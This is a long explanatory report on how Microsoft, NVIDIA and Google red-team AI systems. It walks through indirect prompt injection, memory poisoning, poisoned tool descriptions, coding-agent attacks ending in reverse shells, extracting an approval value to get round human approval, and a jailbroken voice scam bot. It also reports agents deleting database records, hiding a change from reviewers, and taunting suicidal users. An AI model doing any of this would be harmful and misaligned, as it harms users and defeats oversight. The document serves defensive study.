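According to Fabian and Crisp, locking down systems and models can greatly reduce the risk from many attacks, especially data poisoning and backdoors, which require tampering with something the company controls. Defenders can also detect many attacks on AI with standard security methods. Prompt attacks and harmful content are harder to address, and may need several layers of protection as well as checks on the model's inputs and outputs.

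Harang is more optimistic. In Dark Reading's *Nvidia Embraces LLMs & Commonsense Cybersecurity Strategy* (2024), he says that once developers have worked out how data enters and leaves a model, securing these systems is "not intrinsically more difficult" than securing others. But his slides repeat the phrase "Unfortunately, this is just how [X] works", where X may be RAG, Markdown or guardrails. Access controls can limit which documents a model reads, and a sandbox can contain the code it writes, but neither makes the model ignore an instruction in a document it is allowed to read. He treats guardrails as a supplement, better suited to managing ordinary users than to stopping attackers. In July 2026 NVIDIA reached a similar conclusion about agents, reporting that controls outside the model worked and that instructions telling the model to behave closed none of the gaps.

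Microsoft wrote in 2025 that reliably detecting every indirect prompt injection remains an open research problem, and its guidance tells developers to assume that such injections are inevitable. The company therefore also tries to design products in which a successful injection does no harm. Precise permissions can keep a confidential file out of Copilot's reach, and blocking the routes out can stop data from being sent elsewhere. If neither is enough, the product asks the user for approval. For example, Copilot in Outlook can draft an email, but the user has to approve and send it. NVIDIA warned in January 2026 that people who must repeatedly approve an agent's actions may start doing so without reading them.

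## What tests of AI agents found in 2025 and 2026

With an email assistant that only drafts messages, the user decides whether to send them. An agent may send them itself, retain what it read last week and pass data to tools run by other companies. Microsoft's incident-response staff say a prompt injection in a summariser can skew a summary, while one in an agent can start an action.

In April 2025, Microsoft's red team published its first list of the ways agents fail, *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, by Bryan, Severi and colleagues. The paper names five abilities that most agents have in some combination: acting without supervision, observing their surroundings, changing them, remembering, and working with other agents. Each ability makes a prompt injection more useful to an attacker. If an email copilot has a memory, a scammer's instruction can outlast the conversation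 it arrived in, and if the copilot works with other agents, it may pass the instruction on to them.

Agents are also harder to test. Lynch and Harang point out that once a model's output goes back to it as input, the number of possible paths through a task grows exponentially. An agent that chooses among ten actions at each of ten steps has ten billion possible paths, too many for any team to try. Lynch and Harang say an attack needs two conditions, both of which a tester can check. The attacker must be able to get text to the model, and that text must be able to trigger something later on.

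### Microsoft's forecast and its revision

The April list contains 27 failures. Ten are possible only in agents, and the other 17 were already familiar from other AI systems but are more likely or more damaging in agents. The red team compiled the list by interviewing outside agent developers, consulting groups across Microsoft, reviewing code and attacking some existing systems. Microsoft later called the list "largely forward-looking", although it was based partly on testing.

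Some of the 27 failures involve no attacker. In one scenario, an agent whose job is to add records to a database finds the storage nearly full and deletes the existing records to make room. In a security failure specific to agents, an attacker adds ten agents to a system that decides by consensus and has them all vote the same way.

The June 2026 revision adds seven types of failure, and Microsoft gives four reasons for it. One is the sudden popularity of OpenClaw, a personal assistant. Microsoft's *Running OpenClaw safely* (2026) explains that OpenClaw combines untrusted code and untrusted instructions in a single loop. Another reason is the spread of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect models to outside tools. Researchers published 99 numbered security flaws in MCP-related software in 2025. The other two are that companies had started to use agents that operate a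 computer through its screen, and that the red team had spent twelve months attacking deployed agents.

| Added in June 2026 | What happens | Nearest entry in the April 2025 list |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic supply chain compromise | An attacker alters an outside component that the agent relies on, such as a plugin or prompt template, so that its text gives the agent new instructions. | Function compromise |
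| Goal hijacking | Instructions that look like part of the task quietly change the agent's final goal without taking over the agent completely. | Agent compromise |
| Inter-agent trust escalation | A compromised agent claims a false identity or wider permissions, and the agent that hands out tasks accepts the claim without checking. | Agent impersonation |
| Computer-use visual attack | A screen or image carries instructions that the agent reads but a person would overlook. | None |
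| Session context contamination | An attacker introduces information early in a session that skews the agent's later steps, though no single step sets off a safety control. | Memory poisoning |
| MCP and plugin abuse | An attacker exploits the trust built into tool connections, for example by making one malicious server override the behaviour of trusted ones. | Function compromise |
| Capability disclosure | The agent reveals internal details, such as the names of its tools or the rules for when it must ask for approval. | None |

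Microsoft says the year's operations confirmed some of its forecasts and disproved others, but it doesn't identify the disproved ones in its June announcement. It describes frequencies there only in words, such as "very high frequency", and doesn't give the number of operations or any success rates.

The frequent failures it does name include indirect prompt injection, memory poisoning and the bypassing of human approval, all of which the April list classed as already familiar from other AI systems. None of the six security failures that Microsoft had considered unique to agents is among them, which suggests the forecast was weakest there. Bryan and colleagues had expected all six mainly in systems made up of several agents, so the forecasts may have been wrong, or the testers may have met few such systems. Microsoft still considers such failures a concern, since inter-agent trust escalation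 is one of the additions.

### How the testers got in, and what they did next

Indirect prompt injection was the most reliable way to attack an agent. Bryan and colleagues had predicted in April 2025 that it might be the most significant failure, because many agents read outside material and one injection can lead to other failures. The testers often combined it with memory poisoning, in which the injected text gets the agent to store an instruction that it later retrieves and follows.

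An assistant's memory helps an attacker because an instruction that gets in once affects later sessions without further effort. If each injected email independently has a 5% chance of getting its instruction into memory, an attacker who sends 20 has a 64% chance that at least one succeeds.

Bryan and colleagues tested the combination on an email assistant they had built with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The assistant could answer an email, ignore it or notify the user, and it chose for itself what to remember. The testers first sent it an email with an ordinary question about documentation and a request to secretly send future replies about the company's code to an outside address as well. They then sent it 30 harmless emails, ten of which concerned the code and called for a reply. The assistant forwarded the correspondence to the attacker in four of those ten cases.

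In the other six, the assistant had answered without checking its memory. When the testers changed its standing instructions to encourage it to search its memory before every reply, the attack succeeded more than 80% of the time. A developer might make the same change just to get better answers. The poisoned assistant still handled unrelated emails correctly, so its owner would have had little reason to suspect anything. When the attack plainly told the assistant to forward emails, it often mentioned the forwarding in its reply, but the subtler request made it answer the sender first and forward the thread separately.

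The test was small. Four successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 12% to 74%, and the paper doesn't give the count behind the 80%. The increase is still believable because the testers had seen why the first attempts failed and had removed that cause. But the assistant was a test model, so the results are weak evidence of how often the attack would work on a finished product with its own filters.

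Many of the highest-impact attacks depended on first getting the agent to disclose internal details, which Microsoft's testers could often do just by asking. An attacker who learns an agent's tool names and approval rules knows which commands to inject and which actions will pass without a check. This makes the leak more serious than a chatbot revealing its hidden instructions, which is mainly embarrassing. The earlier Microsoft operation also began with internal details, in that case the names of an application's Python functions.

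The testers bypassed human approval more consistently than they exploited any other failure. In several operations, text from outside led to outcomes such as data theft, and no one had to do anything beyond starting the agent.

### Poisoned tool descriptions

An agent reads a plain-language description of what a tool does and when to call it, so whoever writes that description is writing part of the model's prompt. A conventional supply chain attack, like the one on Amazon Q, delivers malicious code. But an attacker can also redirect the agent by changing only a tool's description, and a scanner that looks for malicious programs would not detect the attack.

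Microsoft's incident-response staff describe how this could work in a finance department. The department's agent has access to the list of approved suppliers, to email, and to an outside company's tool that checks bank details. The manager responsible for the agent has approved that tool, but nobody has done a separate security review. The attack then takes four steps:

1. Someone changes the outside tool's description. Its name and the summary that users see stay the same, but the new text tells the agent to collect the last thirty unpaid invoices and attach a summary of them to each request, supposedly to help detect fraud.
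2. The new description takes effect at once, because a change of wording doesn't trigger a new approval.
3. An analyst asks the agent a routine question about a supplier. The agent gathers the invoices and sends the summary along with the bank details.
4. The tool returns a believable answer and passes the summary to the attacker.

Each action is legitimate on its own. The agent reads the invoices with the analyst's own permissions and sends them to a server already on the company's list of permitted destinations. Microsoft presents this as an attack pattern and identifies no victim. It credits the security company Invariant Labs with first disclosing the techniques in April 2025 and says they appeared in 2026 against a growing range of company agents.

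NVIDIA's red team found a related attack that uses the files where developers keep instructions for coding agents. In *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, published in April 2026, a malicious code library checked whether it was running inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. If so, it wrote an instruction file telling the agent to add a five-minute delay to the developer's program and leave the change out of its summary for reviewers. The library was already running code on the machine, so it could have done damage without the agent. But the agent let it put a change into the project under the name of a tool the developer trusted, with a summary that omitted the change.

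### Contaminating a long session

An agent working on a long task keeps adding to its context, the text the model uses to choose its next step. An attacker who gets text into that context early can influence many later decisions.

An attacker could plant a market report claiming that one certificate is the best sign of a reliable firm, and an AI purchasing agent could read it early in its comparison of suppliers. The agent might later find that only one supplier holds the certificate, rank that supplier first, and treat the usual reference check as unnecessary. The report contains no command, and each later step follows sensibly from what the agent has already read, so a filter that examined each document and action separately would probably pass them all.

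Session contamination resembles the Crescendo jailbreak, which also works in small steps. In Crescendo, though, the user is the attacker and knows where the conversation is going, while in session contamination the user may be the victim. Session contamination also differs from memory poisoning, because the planted information disappears when the session ends unless the agent saves it.

Microsoft reports that contamination was highly effective in its red-team operations. It was also hard to detect, because detection requires analysing the agent's behaviour over the whole session, and most of the systems tested had no way to do this. Microsoft recommends recording where each piece of context came from, separating outside text from trusted instructions, watching for unusual build-ups of material, and limiting how much outside content can affect a session.

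Recording that the market report came from the web would not show whether the report was honest. Markers that separate trusted from untrusted text can fail, as Spotlighting did when Nasr and colleagues attacked it with an automated search. Limiting outside content is more dependable, but it would also keep the purchasing agent from reading useful reports.

### NVIDIA's attacks on coding tools

In October 2025, NVIDIA's testers published a more detailed example of an indirect injection in *From Assistant to Adversary*, which describes attacks on agents that can run commands on a developer's computer with the developer's own permissions. The testers prepared with the kind of internal detail that Microsoft's testers had found useful, including the hidden instructions of Cursor, a popular AI coding tool. Those instructions tell the agent to read a project's issues (reports of problems) and pull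 requests, both of which strangers can often write.

The testers set up an invented Python library and posted an issue in which they claimed that its Windows version was broken. They included a command that they said would reproduce the error, but it downloaded and ran their own program. They first tried this on a demonstration version of Anthropic's Computer Use agent, which Anthropic had released with a warning about prompt injection and advice to run it only in isolation. When asked to help with the open issues, the agent ran the command and gave the testers a reverse shell, a connection through which they could control the machine.

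Cursor read the same issue, warned the user about the command and refused to run it. The testers then moved the download into a separate Python package and submitted a pull request that added the package to the library's list of required software. When a user asked Cursor to review the open pull requests, it installed the required packages to test the changes. Installing the testers' package ran the hidden command, which again gave them control of the machine.

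Cursor's check looked for dangerous commands in text, and the second attack's text contained none. A hurried human reviewer might also have chosen to install the package, but the user had asked only for a review. NVIDIA assumed that the user had let Cursor run commands automatically, and didn't report how many attempts either attack took. Its demonstration shows that the attacks were possible in the autumn of 2025, but Cursor may have changed since.

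NVIDIA's November 2025 post on running model-written code covers the PandasAI flaw, which its testers found during a routine check of an internal analytics tool. One of the post's two examples uses an injected prompt. In the other, which involves no prompt injection, the testers replaced the language model with a few lines of code that always returned the attacker's program, then asked a harmless question about sales by country. The application ran the program, which opened the computer's calculator. A better-behaved model would make such an attack harder to start, but the application would still run any code the model returned.

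### What the two teams recommend

NVIDIA advises developers to "assume prompt injection" when designing or assessing an agent. It says the safest option is to restrict the agent to workflows that developers have defined in advance. If the agent needs more freedom, NVIDIA recommends requiring human approval for sensitive commands. If nobody will be watching, it recommends running the agent in a separate virtual machine with little access to the network or company data. Containers on the developer's own computer provide some isolation, but less than a virtual machine. NVIDIA also recommends running model-written code in a separate sandbox for each user or session, so that one person's malicious request can't reach another's data. In January 2026 it added that developers should block agents from writing to their own configuration files, since an attacker who changes one may control the agent's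 behaviour for a long time.

Microsoft's June recommendations deal mainly with the parts companies use to build agents. Microsoft advises companies to keep an inventory of every plugin, prompt template and tool description, to check where tools come from before installing them, and to lock each tool's version so that nobody can change it unnoticed. It also tells reviewers to treat tool descriptions as code.

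The two sets of repairs stop different attacks. A virtual machine with limited network access would have confined the intruder who got in through Cursor, but it wouldn't have protected the finance department's invoices, which left through a permitted connection. Locking the tool's description to one version would have prevented that theft, because the altered text could not have taken effect without a review. It wouldn't stop a tool that was malicious from the start, so Microsoft also recommends scanning descriptions for hidden instructions. Its incident-response staff also recommend checking the data in each outgoing request, which could have caught the invoices regardless of what the agent had read.

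None of these posts gives attack success rates with the repairs in place. The best support for the repairs comes from NVIDIA's July 2026 review of agents ranging from simple coding tools to assistants that run all day. The four recurring failures were weak access control, tools that run code, unrestricted outgoing connections, and passwords or keys stored in plain text. Security teams already know how to deal with most of these.

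Microsoft also wants every agent in a group to prove its identity cryptographically instead of being trusted because of its position in the workflow. That would stop an impostor, but a genuine agent can still pass on a malicious message. Microsoft reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was nearly immune to prompt injection in a simulated marketplace where smaller models were vulnerable. However, Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes larger networks in which single malicious messages spread and even GPT-5 struggled.

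## Testing for harmful content and harm to users

The attacks on agents caused familiar security losses, such as stolen invoices or a stranger in control of a developer's machine. A generative model can also do harm when nobody has broken in and every access control works. It may give a suicidal person a cruel answer, help a scammer cheat a pensioner out of her savings, or draw every secretary as a woman. Microsoft's red team has published more about testing for these responsible-AI harms than Google's or NVIDIA's.

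### How a security team came to test for harm

Siva Kumar told Ray that Microsoft had merged its security testers with Poursabzi's researchers because security and responsible AI were "different facets of the same coin". He wanted to look at all of a system's risks together before any customer used it.

Microsoft reported in 2023 that dozens of security and responsible-AI experts had spent hundreds of hours looking for new risks in Bing Chat before its release, in addition to earlier tests of GPT-4 itself. The goals Microsoft listed for such testing ranged from stealing a model to getting it to repeat stereotypes or glorify violence.

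Bullwinkel and colleagues chart the team's operations from 2021 to 2024, and a growing share of them tested for harm rather than security flaws. They write that they saw such harms more often as developers put models into more applications, and that the team invested heavily in finding them. Part of the increase may come from having more people looking, since the team doubled in size in one year, according to *AIRT Wrapped*, a set of conference slides (Bryan, 2024). The team tested about 100 systems that year, and the slides list seven subjects from the work. Four are kinds of harmful content (weapons of mass destruction, misinformation, explicit material, and bias) and three are security failures. The team's favourite subject was still indirect prompt injection.

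### Users who attack and users who don't

Bullwinkel and colleagues think it is probably worse when an ordinary user triggers harmful content by accident than when an adversarial user sets out to get it.

That seems right for content that hurts whoever reads it. Someone who spends an hour coaxing racist abuse out of a chatbot wanted it, but if a customer who asked about train times gets the same abuse, the product is entirely at fault.

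Imitating an ordinary user seems like the wrong way to test for content that is dangerous because of what somebody might do with it. An ordinary user who comes across instructions for making a nerve agent will probably close the window, while a person who worked to extract them may have a use for them. A team therefore has to ask who would be hurt, and how, before it decides which user to imitate.

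A test can also leave out ordinary users without anyone noticing. *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (Haider, Perez-Becker and colleagues, 2024) describes how Microsoft's red team tested the company's small Phi-3 models by playing two characters. The "intermediate adversary" used encodings and published jailbreaks. The "low-skilled adversary" was meant to represent a typical chatbot user, but also sought harmful content, only by asking for it directly. Neither role tested whether an innocent question could get a harmful answer.

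### A voice system built to run scams

In the second of Bullwinkel and colleagues' case studies the user is an adversary, and the person who gets hurt isn't a user at all. The testers wanted to know whether a state-of-the-art language model could persuade people to take risks, so they built an automated swindler around it in three steps:

1. They wrote a prompt assuring the model that nobody would come to harm, which got it to accept the task. The prompt also described persuasion techniques it could use.
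2. They connected the model's output to a text-to-speech program that could vary its tone and sound like a real person.
3. They connected a speech-to-text program to the input, so that the victim could simply talk.

The second and third steps use readily available tools without exploiting any flaw in them. The scam depends on the first step, where the team recorded the weakness as insufficient safety training. A conventional red team might have found nothing to report, since the system doesn't break into anyone's computer and the victim hands over the money himself.

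The proof of concept shows that a person with modest skills could build such a scam system, but Bullwinkel and colleagues give no figures for how many people would fall for it. A fair trial would be awkward to run, because volunteers who know they are in a study are on their guard, and deceiving strangers would be wrong. The paper also doesn't compare the model with one that a criminal could download and run. If the downloaded model worked equally well, better safety training in Microsoft's products would protect the company's reputation more than it protected potential victims.

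### Fifty pictures per prompt

In the fourth case study, which involved no adversary, the testers asked a text-to-image generator for pictures of people in everyday situations without specifying their gender. One prompt described a secretary talking to a boss in a conference room. The testers sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the gender of the people in every picture by hand.

Repeating a prompt addresses a difficulty behind the sixth of Microsoft's eight lessons, that responsible-AI harms are pervasive but hard to measure. Testers can usually reproduce a security flaw, explain it and judge its severity. But when a prompt produces something harmful, they may not know how often it would do so again, why it did, or whether other people would agree that the result was harmful.

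Bias is a further problem because a single picture can't show it. A picture of a male boss and a female secretary is unobjectionable on its own, so a reviewer who judged the 50 pictures one at a time might pass them all. The harm comes from the proportions of men and women shown in each role across the whole set. A user who wants an illustration for a presentation sees only one or two pictures, too few to reveal those proportions.

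Fifty pictures are enough to detect a strong bias but not a mild one. If the generator drew a woman as the secretary in 45 of them, the true rate would probably lie between about 79% and 96%, well above an even split. If it drew a woman in 30, the true rate could be from about 46% to 72%, which includes an even split. Bullwinkel and colleagues print sample pictures but not the counts, so readers can't tell whether the testers' results ruled out an even split.

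The testers also had to decide what to compare the counts with. They could use an even split or the actual proportion of women among secretaries. The second would make a large imbalance look accurate. Microsoft recorded the impact as content that may worsen gender stereotypes, which suggests that an imbalance would still count as harmful if it matched the workforce. Labelling by hand also has limits, because the labeller can judge gender only from hair, clothes and faces, and so relies on some of the conventions that the test is meant to examine.

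### Where the testers need an expert

Bullwinkel and colleagues' fifth lesson is that the human element of red teaming is crucial. They use language models as scorers and find them good enough for simple questions, such as whether an answer contains hate speech, but not for subjects that required them to consult experts.

Testers need specialist knowledge to judge some outputs. A chatbot that recommends ten times the correct dose of a drug may write as smoothly as one that gets it right, so a tester without medical training has no reason to question the dose. In tests involving weapons, an amateur may report textbook chemistry as a serious finding, or miss the one detail that a competent chemist couldn't have worked out alone. Microsoft recommends that customers building their own products choose testers to suit the product, such as medical experts for a chatbot that helps health care providers.

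Experts also cost more and take longer to find than general testers, so teams tend to call them only after they suspect a problem. This means a general tester has to recognise that an answer might be dangerous before asking a doctor about it. Including a doctor from the start avoids this, which is presumably why the guidance covers the use of experts in its advice on planning.

### The Phi-3.5 test in four languages

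Language raises the same difficulty, and Microsoft has published one detailed test. Phi-3.5, announced in August 2024, was meant to work in several languages, whereas the red team had tested the original Phi-3 models only in English. Haider and colleagues report that the team recruited fluent speakers to test the larger Phi-3.5 model, Phi-3.5-MoE, in Chinese, Spanish and Dutch, with English as the baseline. They worked by hand and used three methods:

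- They translated the same set of harmful requests into each language and compared the answers.
- They added well-known jailbreaks to requests that the model normally refused.
- They drew the model into role-play over several turns, sometimes in situations specific to a culture.

The model behaved similarly in all four languages. It usually refused direct requests and resisted common jailbreaks. It refused slightly more often in English, but the testers found no significant difference in how much harmful content it produced. It often refused in English even when the request was in another language, which is safe but of little use to someone who can't read English.

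Using role-play over several turns, the testers got the model to produce sexual and violent content, fake news and hate speech in every language they tested, including English. Dutch and Chinese scenarios with local settings also worked, but the model produced similar content when the testers moved them into English. The model's main weakness was therefore long conversations, and translation added little.

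Safety training in English seems to have carried over to Chinese, Spanish and Dutch, which is reassuring, but all three languages have a great deal of text available for training. Haider and colleagues say the team didn't test less common languages extensively and that the safety training may not carry over as well to those languages. They also give no counts for the manual test, so "similar" is the testers' own summary.

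The table shows Phi-3.5-MoE's results on two of the paper's automated tests, which cover some of the same languages. In the first, GPT-4 judged whether the model refused each of about 2,800 malicious prompts per language. The second measured how often the model produced content of at least moderate severity (3 or more on a scale from 0 to 7) when a simulated user asked it to continue harmful text.

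| Language | Malicious prompts refused | Harmful continuations |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 65.9% | 0.7% |
| Japanese | 71.4% | 0.8% |
| French | 86.5% | 1.0% |
| Spanish | 87.8% | 0.8% |
| German | 88.0% | 1.0% |

The model refused far less often in Chinese than in Spanish, yet it didn't produce more harmful text. This fits the testers' impression that refusals varied more than harm did. An answer that isn't a refusal may still be harmless, for example if the model lectures the user or misunderstands the request. But the two tests used different prompts, so some of the Chinese requests that the model didn't refuse may still have gotten harmful answers. Mistral-Nemo, another company's model, showed a similar gap in refusals (70.6% in Chinese and 85.3% in Spanish), so the gap may be due to the prompts or GPT-4's judging as much as to Phi.

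Neither table of results includes Dutch, so the finding for that language depends entirely on the people who typed the prompts. Phi-3.5-MoE was also a poor substitute for human reviewers. When Haider and colleagues asked it to rate toxic speech, its agreement with the reviewers ranged from 0.25 in German to 0.38 in French, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. A larger model would probably do better, but a test that relied on this one alone to identify insults would miss many of them.

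Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge another limit of translating English prompts. Translated prompts test whether the model will say in Dutch what it shouldn't say in English, but they miss anything that is offensive or dangerous only in the Netherlands, because nobody would have put it on the English list. To find those harms, someone who knows the country has to write new prompts and decide what counts as harm there.

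### A chatbot and a user in distress

Some judgements need only a person's sense of how an answer would feel to receive, not specialist knowledge or a foreign language. Haider and colleagues say that testers should ask when a model might make users uncomfortable, whether it might give dangerous advice and whether users are likely to trust it. Bryan lists "defining 'weirdness'" and recognising when people depend on a product too much among the tasks that need a human. Westerhoff, who trained in cognitive neuroscience, said on Microsoft Research's podcast that planning an operation is "almost mechanizing empathy", since testers have to imagine how people will use a product before anyone does.

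In the third case study, the clearest example, testers played a distressed user in a variety of multi-turn conversations with a chatbot. The user might express depressive thoughts or an intention to harm himself. The testers wanted to see how the chatbot responded to someone who needed help and, unlike in the voice scam, they used no trick. They recorded the weakness as improper safety training and the impact as possible damage to the user's mental health.

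Bullwinkel and colleagues present this as work in progress, and they don't report how many conversations the testers held, what the chatbot said or how they decided that an answer was bad. The last omission matters most, because a chatbot that replies to every mention of sadness with a helpline number may satisfy a checklist and still leave people feeling dismissed, while a warm and attentive one may encourage them to talk to it instead of to their families.

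Such failures have occurred in Microsoft's own products. The OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Chatbot Generates Harmful Responses to Sensitive Prompts* (2024), an AI-generated summary in a public monitor of AI incidents, reports that Copilot gave dismissive and taunting answers to people discussing mental health and suicide. It attributes the answers to prompt injection that got past the safety filters, and says that Microsoft investigated and strengthened the filters. This would make the users adversaries, but the entry also reports that the answers distressed them. The two kinds of user are hard to tell apart here because a person in crisis may argue, insist and test the chatbot's limits much as a jailbreaker does.

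The length of the conversation matters too. In an interview in Psychiatric Times (2026), Monperrus and Stenqvist warn that a chatbot may respond properly to the first mention of suicide but give way as the user pushes back, or slowly take on the user's mood. They want tests that run for 20, 50 or 100 exchanges and say that AI safety teams don't perform them, though they are promoting their own testing method. Microsoft did run multi-turn tests of Phi-3, but these lasted only five or eight turns. If a chatbot had a 1% chance of giving a harmful reply at each turn, about 8% of eight-turn conversations would contain one, compared with about 63% of 100-turn conversations. If the risk rises as the user becomes more upset, short tests will understate it further.

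Steenstra (2026) raises the more basic objection that red teaming looks for flaws, while good psychotherapy requires more than their absence. A therapist has to use methods that work, win the patient's trust and help him improve over weeks. Testers playing a role for an afternoon can find a cruel answer but can't find out whether a real user would be better or worse off a month later. Microsoft doesn't sell Copilot as a therapist, so it may reasonably test for less, but people confide in chatbots anyway, and the objection applies to any product they use that way.

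Microsoft's researchers have begun to consult people with relevant experience. For *Designing appropriate crisis management strategies for AI*, a study with the charity Mental Health America, Microsoft Research recruited people who had used chatbots for mental health support or could speak for those who had. It is also supporting a clinician-guided project on "psychological safety red teaming" that will use a chatbot for people in the early stages of cognitive decline.

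Pendse, Gergle and colleagues argue in *When Testing AI Tests Us* that red teaming can also damage testers' mental health in a distinctive way, because they have to play malicious people and ask for the harmful output themselves. Testers have to keep thinking of worse things to ask for, whereas content moderators read what other people wrote.

### Microsoft looks outside the company

In July 2026 Microsoft conceded that even its unusually varied team can't cover all this. Siva Kumar wrote that outside expertise is "no longer supplemental" to red teaming and is in many cases essential. In the same post he announced the External Red Team Alliance, which includes gifts to 18 university laboratories on six continents, with no conditions on how they spend the money. It also includes a network of researchers, practitioners and regional experts who can take part in operations that need knowledge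 of a particular language, culture or technical field.

It is less clear what the alliance will do about harm. Siva Kumar describes two kinds of university research, both on cybersecurity: how people can attack or abuse AI systems, and how AI can help defenders. Because the gifts carry no conditions, no laboratory has to test a Microsoft product. That protects the researchers' independence but doesn't close the gaps in Microsoft's own testing. The network of specialists is more relevant to those gaps, but the post doesn't say how many people have joined, which products they will test, or whether they may publish what they find. The timing is also a reason for some caution, because the alliance was one of several launches. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Launches Flurry of AI Security Initiatives to Combat AI-Enabled Threats* (2026) covers it last, after a new security product, a cybersecurity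 model and a laboratory for offensive research.

### One team or several

Google, by contrast, leaves red teaming for abusive content to its Trust and Safety staff. Fabian and Rosenblatt write that the vast majority of AI security problems appear only once a model is part of a product and can act. That is a good reason for a security team to concentrate on agents, but a model can give a suicidal user a taunting answer without any tools or access to data. NVIDIA's red team, which concentrates on information security, has published almost nothing on harm since 2023.

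The best argument for Microsoft's arrangement is that the two kinds of testing share techniques. Bryan's slides describe an operation against an assistant that could send text messages. Like the Microsoft operation that extracted private user data, it began with prompts in low-resource languages, which made the assistant reveal its internal functions. The assistant was supposed to ask the user for approval before sending a message, but the testers extracted the value that stood for approval and supplied it themselves. The assistant then read data on the device and sent it to them. The theft needed both the language technique, which a content tester would have recognised, and the approval technique, which a security tester would have recognised.

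Separate teams have advantages too. They can apply different standards of proof, since one working exploit is enough to justify fixing a security flaw, while showing that a model's pictures are biased requires counting many of them. Separation also protects each kind of testing from the other's deadlines. In a combined team, tests for stereotypes and tests for data theft compete for the same time, and whoever runs the team decides which matters more. A department that handles abuse on live products presumably also sees what users actually do, which testers otherwise have to imagine.

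Microsoft's team combines fewer kinds of testing than its name suggests. Other groups run the standard benchmarks and estimate how often a failure occurs, outside specialists judge the medical answers, and a separate red team handles conventional break-ins. The team's testers share the work of attacking but leave much of the judging to others. On the published evidence, this is the most sensible division, because different kinds of testing share attack techniques but require different expertise to judge the results.

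None of the three companies has published results that would allow a comparison. The voice scam suggests that separate teams would be weakest at finding harm that is visible only when the model, the voice and the microphone are tested together. A security team would see no break-in, and a content team reading the transcript might see a polite conversation about a bank account. A company with separate teams would have to decide in advance who does the combined testing.

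## Tools that automate attacks and judge the answers

The fluent speakers who tested Phi-3.5 in Dutch could judge each answer well, but a person can only type so many prompts and read so many answers. Microsoft's fourth lesson is that automation can help a red team cover more of the possible risks. Bullwinkel and colleagues write that fully manual testing became impractical because Microsoft was building many more AI products, and each one gave testers more to attack as models began to handle images and sound and use tools.

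Microsoft (2024) describes how the work multiplies. A tester looking for violent content in a chat window has to try several strategies, each several times because the answers vary, and then do the same for every other kind of harm and every other way into the product. Eight kinds of harm, three types of input, 20 strategies and ten tries of each combination make 4,800 conversations, which would take one person six working weeks at three minutes each. Rare failures add to the work. If a prompt causes a failure once in 100 attempts, a tester needs about 300 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it.

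Microsoft released PyRIT, the Python Risk Identification Tool, as open source in February 2024. It began as a set of one-off scripts in 2022, after the team found that Counterfit, its automation tool for older machine-learning systems, didn't suit generative AI. In one exercise on a Copilot, testers picked a kind of harm, generated several thousand malicious prompts and scored the answers in hours instead of weeks. Microsoft doesn't say how many real failures they found, so the example shows that the tool was fast, but not that it was thorough. The company says PyRIT doesn't replace manual probing, which testers often need to find blind spots. They use the tool for routine work and to find areas that a person should examine.

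### One run through PyRIT

Testers can swap and combine the parts of PyRIT, which Microsoft compares to Lego bricks. Datasets hold material such as seed prompts and jailbreak templates. Converters rewrite a prompt, for example by translating it, encoding it or writing it on an image. An attack is a strategy for using the other parts, either in a single message or over a conversation. The target receives the prompt. It is usually a model, but in a test of indirect prompt injection it may be an online storage folder where PyRIT leaves a document for a second target to read. A scorer evaluates the result, and a memory component stores the record.

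Suppose a tester wants to know whether a practice chatbot will reveal a password, "marmalade", that its developer told it to keep secret. The tester writes down the goal and a yes-or-no question for the scorer: does the answer state the password? He sets a limit of five turns and chooses a second model to play the attacker. The first turn might go like this:

| Part | What it receives | What it returns |
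|---|---|---|
| Attacking model | The goal, its instructions and the conversation so far | A message asking for a crossword clue to the password |
| Converter | That message | The same message in French |
| Target | The French message | A clue about something people make from oranges |
| Scorer | The clue and the tester's question | "False", with a note that the answer hints at the word but doesn't state it |
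| Memory | All of the above | The stored conversation, whenever another part needs it |

The score is "false" and four turns remain, so the attacking model receives the clue and writes another message, perhaps asking what people usually spread on toast. If the chatbot now writes "marmalade", the scorer returns "true" and the run ends. The result lists the goal, the type of attack, the number of turns, the running time and the outcome. It also includes the scorer's reason and the conversation, so a person can check the verdict.

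When a target refuses, PyRIT's version of the gradual Crescendo jailbreak removes the failed attempt from the attacking model's memory and tries another angle. Tree of Attacks with Pruning explores several lines of attack and drops the weak ones. Some strategies need no attacking model because they send a fixed script or split a request so that no single message looks unsafe. Microsoft's *Multi-Turn Attacks* states that conversations tend to draw out harmful responses more reliably than single messages, but require more requests.

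The attacking model works best without content moderation, since an ordinary model may refuse to write the attack. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that PyRIT can use uncensored versions of powerful models like GPT-4. Most companies that download PyRIT won't have access to such a model. If they use a weaker attacker, they may record fewer successes and think their product is safer than it is.

Bullwinkel and colleagues admit that the same features would help a criminal, and compare PyRIT to a broom, which can sweep a floor or hit somebody over the head. Microsoft justifies publishing it by arguing that shared tools help defenders throughout the industry, but gives no evidence on who uses it.

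### A model as the judge

PyRIT's earliest scorers only matched text, according to *Scoring Scorers* (Song, 2026). They checked whether an answer contained a password or the word "Sorry", which usually meant a refusal. Matching text would work for most of the marmalade test, though it would miss a chatbot that spelled the word backwards. It can't show whether a paragraph about medicines is dangerous.

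Microsoft therefore began using a language model to score answers. The model receives the answer, instructions and a scoring guide. It returns either a true-or-false judgment of whether the attack reached its goal or a rating of how harmful the answer is. The rating is usually a number from 1 to 5, which PyRIT converts to a scale from 0 to 1.

Song writes that these scorers worked reasonably well but sometimes flagged replies that were off topic or only sounded dangerous. They also passed harmful content that came with disclaimers and polite words. To measure these errors, Microsoft's red team and outside specialists spent months collecting several hundred prompts and answers and grading them by hand, and the company published the results.

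Microsoft's *Scorer Metrics* reports that GPT-4o's ratings were closer to those of human graders on some subjects than on others. The average difference was 0.16 for violent content and 0.34 for a category called "exploits". Neighbouring points on the original scale are 0.25 apart, so the average error was less than one point for violence and more than one for exploits. On a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect, the model and the graders scored 0.85 for violence and 0.49 for exploits. Microsoft counts anything below 0.6 as weak.

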